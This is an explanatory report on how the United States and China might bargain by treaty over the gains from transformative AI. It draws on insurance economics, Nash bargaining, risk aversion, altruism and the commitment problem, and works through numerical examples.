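# International bargaining over the gains from transformative AI: risk aversion, altruism and commitment

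## The bargain: sharing a prize before anyone knows who will win it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build it first, and neither can be sure of profiting most. The idea of international bargaining over the gains is that such countries agree by treaty how to divide them while each still has a real chance of ending up behind. The subject draws on the economics of insurance, bargaining theory and the study of why states keep or break treaties. As applied to AI, the idea goes back to a few pages in a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a detailed version for the United States and China appeared in March 2026.

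Suppose two countries are building ever stronger AI, and one of them may eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources if it chooses. Before anyone knows which country that will be, the two governments sign a treaty requiring the winner to give the loser an agreed share. Each might sign partly because it prefers a safe share to a gamble on everything, and partly because it cares a little about the people in the other country. The main obstacle is that nobody can force the winner to hand over the share when it falls due.

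The value of such a treaty depends on how lopsided the outcome would be without it. President Trump takes the extreme view that "whoever wins AI wins," as he told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He gave this as a reason for keeping the American lead over China. If he is right, both countries have a great deal to insure against, much more than if the race ends with several countries close together.

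### Why the deal has to come first

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, compares the bargain to insurance. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In the paper's example, a homeowner willingly pays a small premium before any storm to avoid a small chance of ruin from lightning. The insurer, which holds thousands of such policies, expects to collect slightly more than it pays out. Once lightning has struck the house, the insurer would be taking on a certain loss and would accept no premium smaller than the repair bill. People make such deals "early, or never", as Forethought puts it, because the trade exists only while both outcomes are still possible.

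A treaty between two great powers resembles mutual insurance, in which members pay into a pot that compensates whoever suffers a loss. The arrangement works unusually well here because one power loses exactly when the other wins, so there is always a winner who can compensate the loser. Neither side has to pay an outside insurer a premium for carrying the risk.

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that when countries don't know who will win, they usually don't know what the prize is worth either. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and had never dealt with an equity market, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets. A government could similarly sign away its share of a transformed economy for little in return.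 Forethought still favours early deals between major powers, which it rates as the most promising of the deals it examines and also the least tractable.

### Two sisters and a house

The terms economists use for such bargains also apply to a family inheritance. An aunt is going to leave her $400,000 house to one of her two nieces, and the sisters know that each has an even chance of getting it.

Utility is a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A sister who valued every dollar equally would be indifferent between this gamble and a sure $200,000. Most people value the first $200,000 more than the second, because the first clears the debts and buys a flat, while the second buys a bigger flat. Utility is concave when each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.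 A person with concave utility is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout.

Each sister's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount she values exactly as much as the gamble. If her utility grows with the square root of her money, and we ignore whatever else she owns, that amount is $100,000, half the gamble's expected value of $200,000. (The square root of 400,000 is about 632, half of that is 316, and 316 squared is about 100,000.) Either sister would therefore prefer any sure sum above $100,000 to waiting for the will. Giving each sister slightly more than $100,000 uses a little over $200,000 of the house's $400,000 value. The rest is the surplus from a deal, which the sisters can divide however they like.

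Each niece will compare every offer with her disagreement point, which is what she expects if they agree on nothing. At the start, that is the even gamble. If the aunt begins hinting that she favours the elder niece, the elder niece's disagreement point improves and she will hold out for more than half.

Sisters also tend to care about each other. The altruism weight, α, is how much one party values the other's utility relative to her own. It is 0 for a completely selfish person and 1 for someone who values both equally. At α = 0.5, the elder sister values an improvement in the younger one's life half as much as an equal improvement in her own, and she might share some of the money even without an agreement. The weight is presumably much lower between governments.

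If the sisters agree to split the house, they can sign a contract before a notary, and a court will hold the heir to it. Without a court, they have a commitment problem. Both want the deal in advance, but whoever inherits will gain by breaking it, and nothing binds her. The other sister can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to her even when it is made. Countries face the same problem. As Forethought notes, no more powerful body enforces agreements between the United States and China, and the threat of sanctions or a damaged reputation, the usual substitute, hardly deters a country that is about to gain control of nearly everything.

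Time inconsistency is a related problem, and it can affect even a person acting alone. At midnight, someone sets an alarm for six because she thinks it best to get up early, but at six she prefers to stay in bed. The heir's preferences can change in the same way. She sincerely wanted to share before the lawyer read out the will, but afterwards she prefers to keep the house, because the plan to share had protected her against a loss that she now knows she will not suffer.

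### Money, access and power

The sisters can sell the house and split the proceeds, but the gains from transformative AI are harder to value and divide. A treaty might share money, access to AI systems, or power, and a country could receive a large share of one and none of the others.

Money is the simplest thing to share, and the giver could need to part with only a small fraction of its income. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its national income, spent on foreign aid, would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. Going from zero to 0.1% would then matter enormously, and going from 0.1% to 10% much less. They also calculate that the world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or double about six times, for 5% of its output to provide every person alive with $40,000 a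 year. The Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits, would also share money.

Access means the use of models, chips and research. When Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, he spoke of helping the countries of the Global South with "capacity building", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). By contrast, on November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restriction shows why access is awkward to include in an early treaty. Money paid after the race doesn't affect who wins, but chips and models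 handed over during the race help the recipient to win, so the leading country would be giving up part of its lead as well as part of the prize.

Power is the ability to decide what happens, and to refuse. A country can be rich on another's payments and still have no say in whether they continue. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, goes further than payments by spreading the capacity to build AI and to resist whoever misuses it. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the major powers deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that echoes nuclear deterrence. This summary of the plan includes no cash transfers.

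Bostrom and his co-authors think the insurance argument carries over from money to power for ordinary people. They write that most of us would rather be certain of power over one life, our own, than accept a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. That seems right for typical individuals who want control over their own affairs. But the people who would negotiate a treaty have spent their careers seeking power over others, and their desire for more may diminish more slowly as they gain it. Forethought uses the terms "resource-sharing" and "power-sharing" almost interchangeably, which obscures the possibility that a leader who is cautious about national wealth could be reckless about national dominance.

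### A country is not a person

All of this treats a country as if it were one of the sisters. Giving a country a utility function means assuming that it ranks all possible outcomes consistently and chooses among gambles as if it were maximising the average of the numbers attached to those outcomes. No country does this reliably, and a group of sensible people may be unable to do it even in principle. In a cabinet of three ministers, the first might prefer a treaty to delay and delay to an open race. The second might prefer delay, then the race, then the treaty, and the third the race, then the treaty, then delay. By majority vote, the treaty beats delay, delay beats the race, and the race beats the treaty. Majority voting therefore gives the cabinet no consistent ranking, although each minister has one.

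Examples from real governments are messier. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a US Commerce Secretary who favours selling chips to China, a Treasury Secretary who is more hawkish, and a president who has acknowledged both views. The president wants more data centres built in the United States, but midterm voters of both parties had just shown that they oppose unchecked growth. Stated aims also change quickly. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that in late September 2026 Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. Less than eight weeks later he announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

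For a treaty that pays out years later, the biggest problem with treating each side as a single mind is that governments change. The leaders who sign will probably not be the ones who pay, and later leaders may care more or less about foreigners, or fear different things. Forethought adds that a side may be unsure how its own values and ways of deciding will evolve, especially if its officials come to rely on AI advice that they do not fully understand or trust. The simplification is still useful because it is the least one needs to judge whether a deal beats no deal, and it makes hidden assumptions easy to find. A result is weak if it holds only when the leader, the voters and the next government all share one attitude to risk.

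### From a principle to a treaty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if several projects are close to building AI and the first will reap most of the benefit, each is tempted to skimp on precautions to win. He argues that collaboration would ease that pressure and spread the benefits more evenly. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains that he expected compromise over the benefits to be easier than it looks because people have diminishing returns to resources, so a large share satisfies them nearly as well as everything. The guide adds that returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy extra time to live, and not just entertainments that nobody has time for. Later versions of the argument tend to omit this qualification.

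Bostrom thought it best to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, but he saw that few people would then take the project seriously enough to negotiate about it. For the meantime, he proposed a modest step called the common good principle, under which developers would build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow moral ideals that most people share. Principle 23 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which grew out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, is similar but adds the words "rather than one state or organization". Anyone can sign such a principle, since it doesn't specify how large each share would be, who would pay or when.

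Bostrom and colleagues then made the insurance reasoning explicit. They used John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it, and observed that nobody yet knows when, where or by whom advanced AI will be created. Since most actors are risk-averse about wealth, an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributes some of the gains would generally benefit them. Their second argument does not depend on risk aversion. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk that superintelligence goes wrong, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. Her claim under the insurance argument is much weaker, because her country was never going to win the race and so has no potential winnings to offer in exchange.

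In 2026, Forethought added a calculation for two named parties, the United States and China. It assigns each a chance of winning, assumes that both have concave utility, and works out which divisions both would prefer to continuing the race. Forethought also concedes that the veil of ignorance is only partial, because each government knows roughly how many chips and engineers it has and will bargain accordingly.

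Readers of both works raised the same objection, more than a decade apart. One participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group wrote that everybody would support the common good principle beforehand, but that a party that gained the advantage would then be unlikely to share, especially with rivals. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the paper, wrote that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals throughout history. Neither disputes that an early bargain would be attractive, but both doubt that the winner would honour it. The first concluded that collaboration would have to be so intertwined from the start that no party could seize the prize by cheating. This would require the parties to share power during the race, which is a much bigger commitment than making a payment at the end.

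As of late November 2026, nothing the US and Chinese governments had announced would divide the gains from AI. They had a new dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a planned channel for reporting incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also had an understanding on human control of military AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appears in no written statement from the talks.

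## Why risk-averse countries gain from an early deal

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could both agree to a deal in advance, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The case for insurance rests on this preference, and whether they hold it depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Forethought's model quantifies this, and changing its assumptions shows how much the argument depends on each one.

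### A race for 10,000 units

In the model, each country controls 10 units of resources today. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, a thousand times what it had, while the other falls to 1 unit, a tenth of what it had. Only these ratios matter, because the units are arbitrary.

In the model, each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds one point. Going from 10 units to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is worth 4 points and losing is worth 0.

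Let p be the probability that the United States wins, and suppose both governments agree on p. American expected utility from racing is 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 4p, so the American certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units, the amount whose logarithm is 4p. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1−p)) units. At even odds, each country's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units, while a treaty could give each country 5,000.

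The surplus from a deal is then 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | Chinese certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries can gain from a deal unless one is certain to win the race, but the terms become very lopsided as one country's odds improve. At even odds, both prefer any split that gives each at least 1% to racing. When the United States is 99% likely to win, it would accept no less than about 91% of the total, while China would accept as little as 0.01%.

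An equal split is acceptable to both countries across a surprisingly wide range of odds. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so the United States prefers half to the race as long as 4p is below 3.7, which means its chance of winning is below about 92%. The same holds for China, so equal shares suit both countries whenever the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. On these assumptions, even a government that is 90% sure of winning everything would agree to give up half, which is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

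The large gain from an early deal depends partly on the assumption that the race ends in near-total victory. In a milder example in Forethought's appendix, one party ends up with 100 units and the other with 25, each party is equally likely to win, and utility grows with the square root of resources. The gamble is then worth about 56 units to each party. Equal sharing gives each 62.5, so both still gain, but only by about a ninth.

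### What waiting costs

The odds will move as news arrives about chips, models and rival laboratories. Neither side can expect the news to favour it on balance, because if it did, it would already have raised its estimate. The average of tomorrow's possible odds is therefore today's odds. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.)

The surplus, by contrast, falls faster as the odds move away from even than it rises as they move back. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today, and tomorrow's news will move this to either 95% or 65% with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 today and will be either 3,689 or 9,577 tomorrow, an average of 6,633. Any other real news would also lower the expected surplus, so an early deal always has a larger expected surplus than a late one.

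The leading country's interest in hurrying is less obvious. If the two sides always divide the surplus equally, a treaty today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. The United States would get 6,670 on average by waiting a day, so it has a reason to hold out, while China has a reason to sign at once. Forethought argues that China can offer the United States better terms for signing early, and that this concession can come out of the surplus that delay would destroy.

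The conclusion is right, but the explanation is not quite right. Both countries gain from signing early because they dislike gambling on the news. Delay itself destroys nothing, since a treaty signed tomorrow would still divide the same 10,000 units, and China expects to lose whatever the United States expects to gain by waiting. Tomorrow's treaty would give the United States either 8,154 or 5,186 units, a gamble that it values at about 6,503. China would get 1,846 or 4,814, which it values at about 2,981. These values add up to 9,484, which leaves 516 units to be gained by signing today. If the United States got 6,700 and China 3,300, for example, both would do better than by waiting. The total gain from signing today is less than a third of the fall in the expected surplus.

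All this assumes that countries can still make a deal tomorrow, but they can't if the news settles the race. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's post disagrees, arguing that some kinds of agents would compensate the unlucky afterwards without a prior contract, as if an insurer paid everyone whose house had burned down and then collected small premiums from everyone else. Today's governments are not that sophisticated, and the commenter admits there is no guarantee that the agents involved will be by the first time it matters.

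### How much rests on the shape of the curve

Logarithmic utility belongs to a family of utility functions that economists often use, in which the curvature γ sets how fast extra resources lose their value. Utility is r^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for resources r, and the logarithm replaces this formula at γ = 1. At γ = 0 every unit is worth the same. The table gives each country's certainty equivalent at even odds for three fallbacks (the amount the loser keeps). The last column gives the highest probability of winning at which a country would still accept half, when the loser keeps 1 unit.

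| Curvature γ | Loser keeps 1 | Loser keeps 10 | Loser keeps 1,000 | Highest odds at which the favourite accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5,000 | 5,005 | 5,500 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2,550 | 2,661 | 4,331 | 70% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100 | 316 | 3,162 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 1,818 | 99.99% |

Raising risk aversion (γ) from 0.5 to 1 cuts the certainty equivalent from about a quarter of the prize to a hundredth. The range of 8% to 92% shrinks to 30% to 70% at γ = 0.5 and disappears at γ = 0. Nobody has measured γ for a government choosing among outcomes on this scale, so the size of the surplus is close to an assumption.

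Some values of γ are more plausible than others. A country with 10 units today might face a coin flip that would either make it a thousand times richer or take away nine-tenths of its wealth. At γ = 2, it would accept 2 units, a fifth of what it already has, to avoid the flip, and it is hard to think of a great power that cautious. At γ = 1 it would want ten times its current wealth to forgo the flip, and at γ = 0.5 about 255 times, neither of which seems absurd.

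The loser's fallback matters nearly as much. If the loser keeps its current 10 units, the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is about 316. If it ends up with 1,000, because new technology spreads and makes even the loser a hundred times richer, the certainty equivalent is 3,162. The two countries then have 11,000 units to divide, and the surplus falls from 98% of the total to about 43%.

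At the other extreme, logarithmic utility is not a useful model if the loser might end up with nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the country would accept any positive share, however small, to avoid even a tiny risk of losing. This result comes from the formula and is not evidence of how a government facing conquest would bargain.

### Does a bigger prize make sharing easier?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that very large growth would weaken the motive for greed. A Paretotopian outcome is one in which almost everyone ends up better off. The word combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economic term for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

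Drexler begins with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab 90% of it. If it grows a thousandfold, the difference between 50% and 90% looks small to both actors compared with what they have now, so securing a substantial share matters much more than enlarging it.

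Logarithmic utility does not by itself make the difference between a larger and a smaller share matter less as the stock grows. Ninety per cent of any stock is 1.8 times as much as fifty per cent, so the larger share is worth an extra 0.26 points whatever the stock's size. Drexler concedes this in a footnote, writing that most people would be far more motivated to double an income of $100,000 than to turn $100 million into $200 million, although both steps add the same logarithmic utility. His argument therefore relies on perspective, and on the actors facing one large decision rather than a series of small ones. A curvature above 1 would achieve the same result more simply, because the difference in utility between the two shares would then shrink as the stock grew.

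The argument can be rescued without changing the utility function by accounting for the risk that a grab provokes conflict and fails, which Drexler mentions but doesn't quantify. Suppose each actor starts with half the stock, and one who tries to take 90% and fails keeps only what it has today. When the stock is about to grow by half, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41%. When the stock is about to grow a thousandfold, the chance must be above 92%. Taking 90% instead of half adds the same utility in both cases, but an actor who fails loses much more in the second.

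He lists several other things that should make sharing easier, including desires that people can fully satisfy and information goods that many can use at once. But growth cannot fix everything he lists, since some goods are valuable only because others have less of them, and the desire for power over other people "remains problematic".

### How the countries would divide it

The surplus shows that a deal is possible, but not how the two sides would divide the gains. The standard way to predict the division is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over their disagreement points. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, set out the four properties that only this solution satisfies together. It leaves no mutual gain unused and treats identical bargainers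 identically. The division it picks also stays the same if anyone's utility is rescaled or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed.

If the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 3.2 points to it and 0.8 to China. The solution gives the United States the x units that maximise (log x − 3.2) × (log(10,000 − x) − 0.8), which is about 7,850, and leaves about 2,150 for China. If the United States has a 90% chance, the split is roughly 8,850 to 1,150.

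These shares are close to the odds. China has a 20% chance of winning and gets 21.5% for certain. The bargain removes nearly all of the risk while hardly changing what each side could have expected on average. It gives China much less than the equal split, which both sides would also have accepted. Dividing the surplus equally, as in the example about waiting, gives China 4,211 units and its rival 5,789 at the same odds. Both rules are defensible, but they differ by about 2,000 units, a fifth of the whole prize, so the negotiators could disagree substantially even if they agreed on every fact.

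### Caution weakens a bargainer, usually

The deal exists because both countries are risk-averse, but the more risk-averse country gets worse terms. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) cites a 1981 proof by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Someone who fears a breakdown in the talks will concede more to avoid it.

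Their theorem applies when both the prize and the outcome if talks fail are certain. Here the treaty would be safe, but the alternative, a race, is a gamble. Li, Sun and colleagues cover this case for a convenient family of utility functions in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, and find that one side's greater caution always helps the other. The cautious side becomes more eager to agree, and because it values the gamble less, there is also more surplus to divide.

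A difference in risk aversion can greatly change how the gains are split. If both countries have logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, each gets 5,000 units. If China's curvature is 2 instead and the United States' stays at 1, the Nash solution gives about 9,700 units to the United States and 300 to China, even though their chances of winning are still equal. Both governments therefore have good reason to appear less risk-averse than they are, so a public show of indifference to a treaty is weak evidence that a country doesn't want one.

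The result reverses when the agreement is risky. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player must then receive better terms to compensate for the risk. White's *Prudence in Bargaining* similarly finds that a risk-averse player typically receives more when the payoff from agreement is uncertain.

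A real treaty would probably be of this kind, because a country that slows its programme in return for a promise could end up with neither the lead nor the payment, which is worse than having raced. If enforcement is doubtful, the cautious side has a strong case for demanding a larger payment, or for demanding part of it up front. But the same doubt makes the agreement less valuable, and Li and colleagues show that the cautious side's opponent may then lose from that caution as well.

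A government's bargaining strength also depends on which risks it fears. Rausser and Simon show that a bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still be the tougher negotiator, if it is more willing to risk a breakdown or a comparably bad outcome. How carefully a government manages its national debt is therefore a poor guide to how it would bargain over AI, which depends on whether its leaders would really walk away from the talks and race.

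### Countries that want all of it

If both countries value each additional unit as much as the last, the surplus is zero and they have nothing to negotiate. A government might come close to this if its main aim is to spread an ideology or religion as widely as possible, since the last star it reaches would count as much as the first. Forethought makes a similar point about people with impartial moral aims, for whom extra resources may lose less of their value when spent on those aims than when spent on private comforts.

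A deal is still possible when one country is risk-neutral. Suppose the United States has linear utility, China has logarithmic utility and each is equally likely to win. Their certainty equivalents are 5,000 and 100, so nearly half of the prize is surplus. Under the Nash solution, the United States gets about 8,600 units in return for insuring China against losing.

Status is a harder problem. If each government cares only about the size of its lead over the other, and values each unit of lead equally, then any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If they also agree on the odds, no treaty can make both better off. Growth does not help, because the two countries would still compete over who is ahead even if everyone became a thousand times richer. Few governments care only about status, but talk of winning suggests that it matters to them somewhat, and any weight they give it reduces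 the surplus from a deal.

Resources might even gain value as they accumulate. One commenter on Forethought's post thinks it more likely than not that in the deep future military power, and with it bargaining power, will grow more than proportionally with resources. If utility rose with the square of resources, each country would demand at least 7,071 units at even odds to give up the race, and there are only 10,000 to share. (The commenter drew a friendlier moral, that a combined United States and China would be better placed to face an alien civilisation.)

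Disliking a gamble, however, is different from having little use for extra wealth, and a concave utility function doesn't distinguish between them. Volij and Winter separate them using a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which people value every dollar equally but give a favourable outcome less weight than its probability. A government that treated an even chance of winning as if it were one in four would accept a guaranteed 2,500 units or so instead of racing, even though it valued the last unit as much as the first. Linear aims therefore rule out a deal only for governments that also treat probabilities exactly as expected-utility theory requires, and it would be surprising if many did.

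### When half does not feel safe

The model assumes that a country's share under a treaty is secure. But states value resources partly as protection from other states, and even a generous share may offer little protection if a rival holds the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a decisive advantage could replace anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy. A government that believes this may think that only dominance would make it secure, and that the contest would resume after any division.

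Whether the desire for safety favours a treaty depends on how much a country needs in order to feel safe. If each country could defend itself with 20% of the world's resources, a treaty would be more attractive because it would guarantee safety for both, while racing would put it at risk. If safety requires more than half, only one country can be safe, and the treaty offers neither of them what it wants most. Drexler holds that states could achieve a stable defence even with very unequal resources, though he leaves the demonstration for elsewhere. Much of the case for sharing depends on whether he is right, which is a question about weapons rather than utility functions.

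In the bargaining model, the surplus from a deal is largest when the rivals have even odds of winning. But in the race model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which includes a shared risk of catastrophe, evenly matched states are the most tempted to cut corners and speed up, because each fears what the other will do if it wins. Governments would therefore find it hardest to stop racing during negotiations when a binding treaty would be worth most.

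### When each side thinks it will win

The argument so far assumes that both governments agree on the odds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) mentions the same method, which treats the main powers as rational actors with measurable beliefs, as one possible way to evaluate treaties that limit AI. It adds that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Nobody can observe that gap precisely, and each side sees its own laboratories better than the other's, so the two governments may disagree about the odds.

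Governments with logarithmic utility can still reach a deal when both are moderately overconfident. If each gives itself an 80% chance of winning, each has a certainty equivalent of 1,585 units, which leaves a surplus of 6,830. Both prefer an equal split to racing as long as each puts its own chance of winning at no more than 92%. At γ = 0.5 the limit falls to 70%, and with linear utility no fixed split is acceptable to both if they are at all overconfident.

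The parties can do better than a fixed split. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who are about to share a cake that neither has seen. Each gets 20 points of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Both prefer a bet in which Alice takes the whole cake if it is red and Bob takes it if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, compared with 20 from halving it.

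Their theorem generalises the example. An older result by the economist John Harsanyi implies that someone acting for two parties with the same beliefs should give each party's interests a fixed weight. Critch and Russell prove that this fails when beliefs differ. To reach an arrangement that neither party could improve for itself without hurting the other, the person acting for them must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and shift weight over time towards whichever party predicted events better. Contracts between people who disagree therefore tend to contain hidden bets.

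If two governments each claim an 80% chance of coming out ahead, and they have logarithmic utility and equal bargaining weights, the resulting treaty gives 8,000 units to whichever country comes out ahead and 2,000 to the other. Each government values this treaty as much as receiving about 6,060 units for certain, compared with 5,000 from an equal split. The treaty looks like an excellent compromise because a confident government keeps most of what it expects to win.

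The treaty with the bet is better than equal shares only by the governments' own estimates, which cannot both be correct. If the true odds are even, it is worth 4,000 units to each government, 1,000 less than equal shares, because the bet removes part of the insurance that made the deal worthwhile.

Critch (2017) intended *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* to apply to two nations that jointly own a powerful AI system and must decide how far it serves each of them. If that negotiation is difficult, Critch argues, they will fall back on separate systems and an arms race, so making agreements more attractive to parties that disagree could reduce the pressure to race. A commenter on Forethought's post also favors a joint system, a single "consensus" AI that the United States and China would build to pursue what is good instead of dividing resources between the two countries.

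Both of Critch's papers assume that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own beliefs in response. He calls this assumption critical, and it is hard to meet in diplomacy. In the Nash solution, moving the agreed odds from 80% to 90% transfers about 1,000 units to the United States, so each percentage point is worth roughly 100 units to whichever side persuades the other to move. Governments that know this will exaggerate their own chances and discount what the other side tells them. Critch and Russell also require that the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

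## How partial altruism leads a winner to share

So far both countries have been selfish, so the winner of the race keeps 10,000 units and the loser has only 1. But a winner that cares even slightly about the people of the losing country would share some of its gains without a treaty, and a country that expects this has less reason to fear losing.

### The voluntary gift

Suppose each country's payoff is u(own) + α × u(other), where u is its utility from resources and the altruism weight α is 0.01.

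With logarithmic utility, the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to how much a country already has. When the race ends, an extra unit is therefore worth 10,000 times as much to the loser as to the winner. The winner counts the loser's gain at only a hundredth of its own, but giving the unit away still adds 100 times as much to the winner's payoff as keeping it. This advantage shrinks as the loser gets richer, and the winner stops giving when it has exactly 100 times as much as the loser.

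Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2020), in *Altruism and Risk Sharing in Networks*, state the general condition. Whenever a gift takes place, u′(own) = α × u′(other), where u′ is the value of one more unit. For utility with curvature γ, u′ equals r^(−γ), so the condition becomes

other / own = α^(1/γ).

If the loser already has more than this ratio implies, the winner gives nothing. With γ = 1 and α = 0.01, the loser ends up with about 1% of the total, or 99 units instead of 1, and the winner keeps 9,901. The gift lowers the winner's utility from its own share by 0.004 points and adds 0.02 points of satisfaction from the loser's gain.

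The table applies the formula to Forethought's race at even odds. These figures and the later worked examples about the race are this report's own calculations.

| Curvature γ | Loser's units, α = 0.001 | Loser's units, α = 0.01 | Loser's units, α = 0.1 | Certainty equivalent, α = 0 | Certainty equivalent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 2,550 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 909 | 100 | 990 |
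| 2 | 307 | 909 | 2,403 | 2 | 1,653 |

The result is very sensitive to curvature. At γ = 2, a winner with a weight of 0.01 gives away one eleventh of everything. At γ = 0.5, a winner with the same weight gives nothing, because it would give only if it had more than 10,000 times as much as the loser. With linear utility, a winner with any weight below 1 keeps everything.

### What a weight of one per cent does to the bargain

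Under logarithmic utility, each country's certainty equivalent, counted in its own resources, rises from 100 units to about 990. Losing is no longer a disaster, because the loser ends up with 99 units, about ten times the 10 units each country has today. A weight of about a thousandth would be enough to leave the loser no poorer than it is now.

The surplus from a treaty falls modestly, from 9,800 units to about 8,020, but the gain in utility falls by more than half. A selfish country gains 1.7 points from an equal split compared with the race, while a slightly altruistic country facing a slightly altruistic rival gains only 0.7. The highest odds at which the favourite would still accept half fall from 92% to about 86%. A treaty is still well worth having, but a government has much less to fear from leaving the talks.

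(The figure of 990 leaves out one thing. An altruistic government also takes some comfort in whatever its rival receives under a treaty, so the smallest share it would accept is slightly lower, about 968 units.)

A country that loses the race benefits only from its rival's altruism, not from its own. Suppose the United States has an altruism weight of 0.01 and China is entirely selfish. China can expect 99 units if it loses, while the United States can expect 1. At even odds, the Nash bargaining solution gives the United States about 3,450 units and China about 6,550, compared with 5,000 each when both are selfish. China can hold out for more because American altruism makes losing the race less bad for it. A government that knows this has a reason to hide its altruism until the treaty is signed. Altruism also affects threats and promises when the parties deal with each other over time.

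Voluntary gifts help countries most when they are highly risk-averse. At γ = 2, an altruism weight of 0.01 raises the certainty equivalent more than 800-fold, but at γ = 0.5, where countries are only mildly risk-averse, the same weight has no effect.

### Why only lopsided outcomes prompt a gift

Gifts of this kind resemble an insurance policy with a very large deductible. In an example from Bourlès and colleagues, two people care about each other and each has either a good year or a bad one. If the gap between their incomes is small, the luckier one gives nothing. Beyond a threshold that depends on α, the gift always reduces the gap to the same fixed size, however large it was at first. (This holds for a utility function in which absolute differences matter. With the functions used here, it is the ratio between the two that the gift caps.)

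Altruism therefore protects the loser in a milder race only if it is strong enough. In the version that ends with 100 units for the winner and 25 for the loser, with utility growing as the square root of resources, the winner gives nothing unless its weight exceeds 0.5. In the main example with logarithmic utility, if new technology spreads and leaves the loser with 1,000 units, the winner gives only if its weight exceeds 0.1.

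The same paper compares altruism with a system in which people help each other to protect valuable relationships, and so won't pay more than a relationship is worth to them. In a simulation, ten people stand in a line, each connected only to their neighbours, and the person at one end loses income. When the loss is tiny, the relationships insure it well and altruism doesn't insure it at all. When the loss is very large, everyone shares it nearly equally under altruism, but under the relationship system the victim bears almost all of it, because the payments needed exceed what the relationships are worth. Since losing an AI race would be an enormous loss, this is an argument for taking even weak altruism seriously as a supplement to diplomatic reputation.

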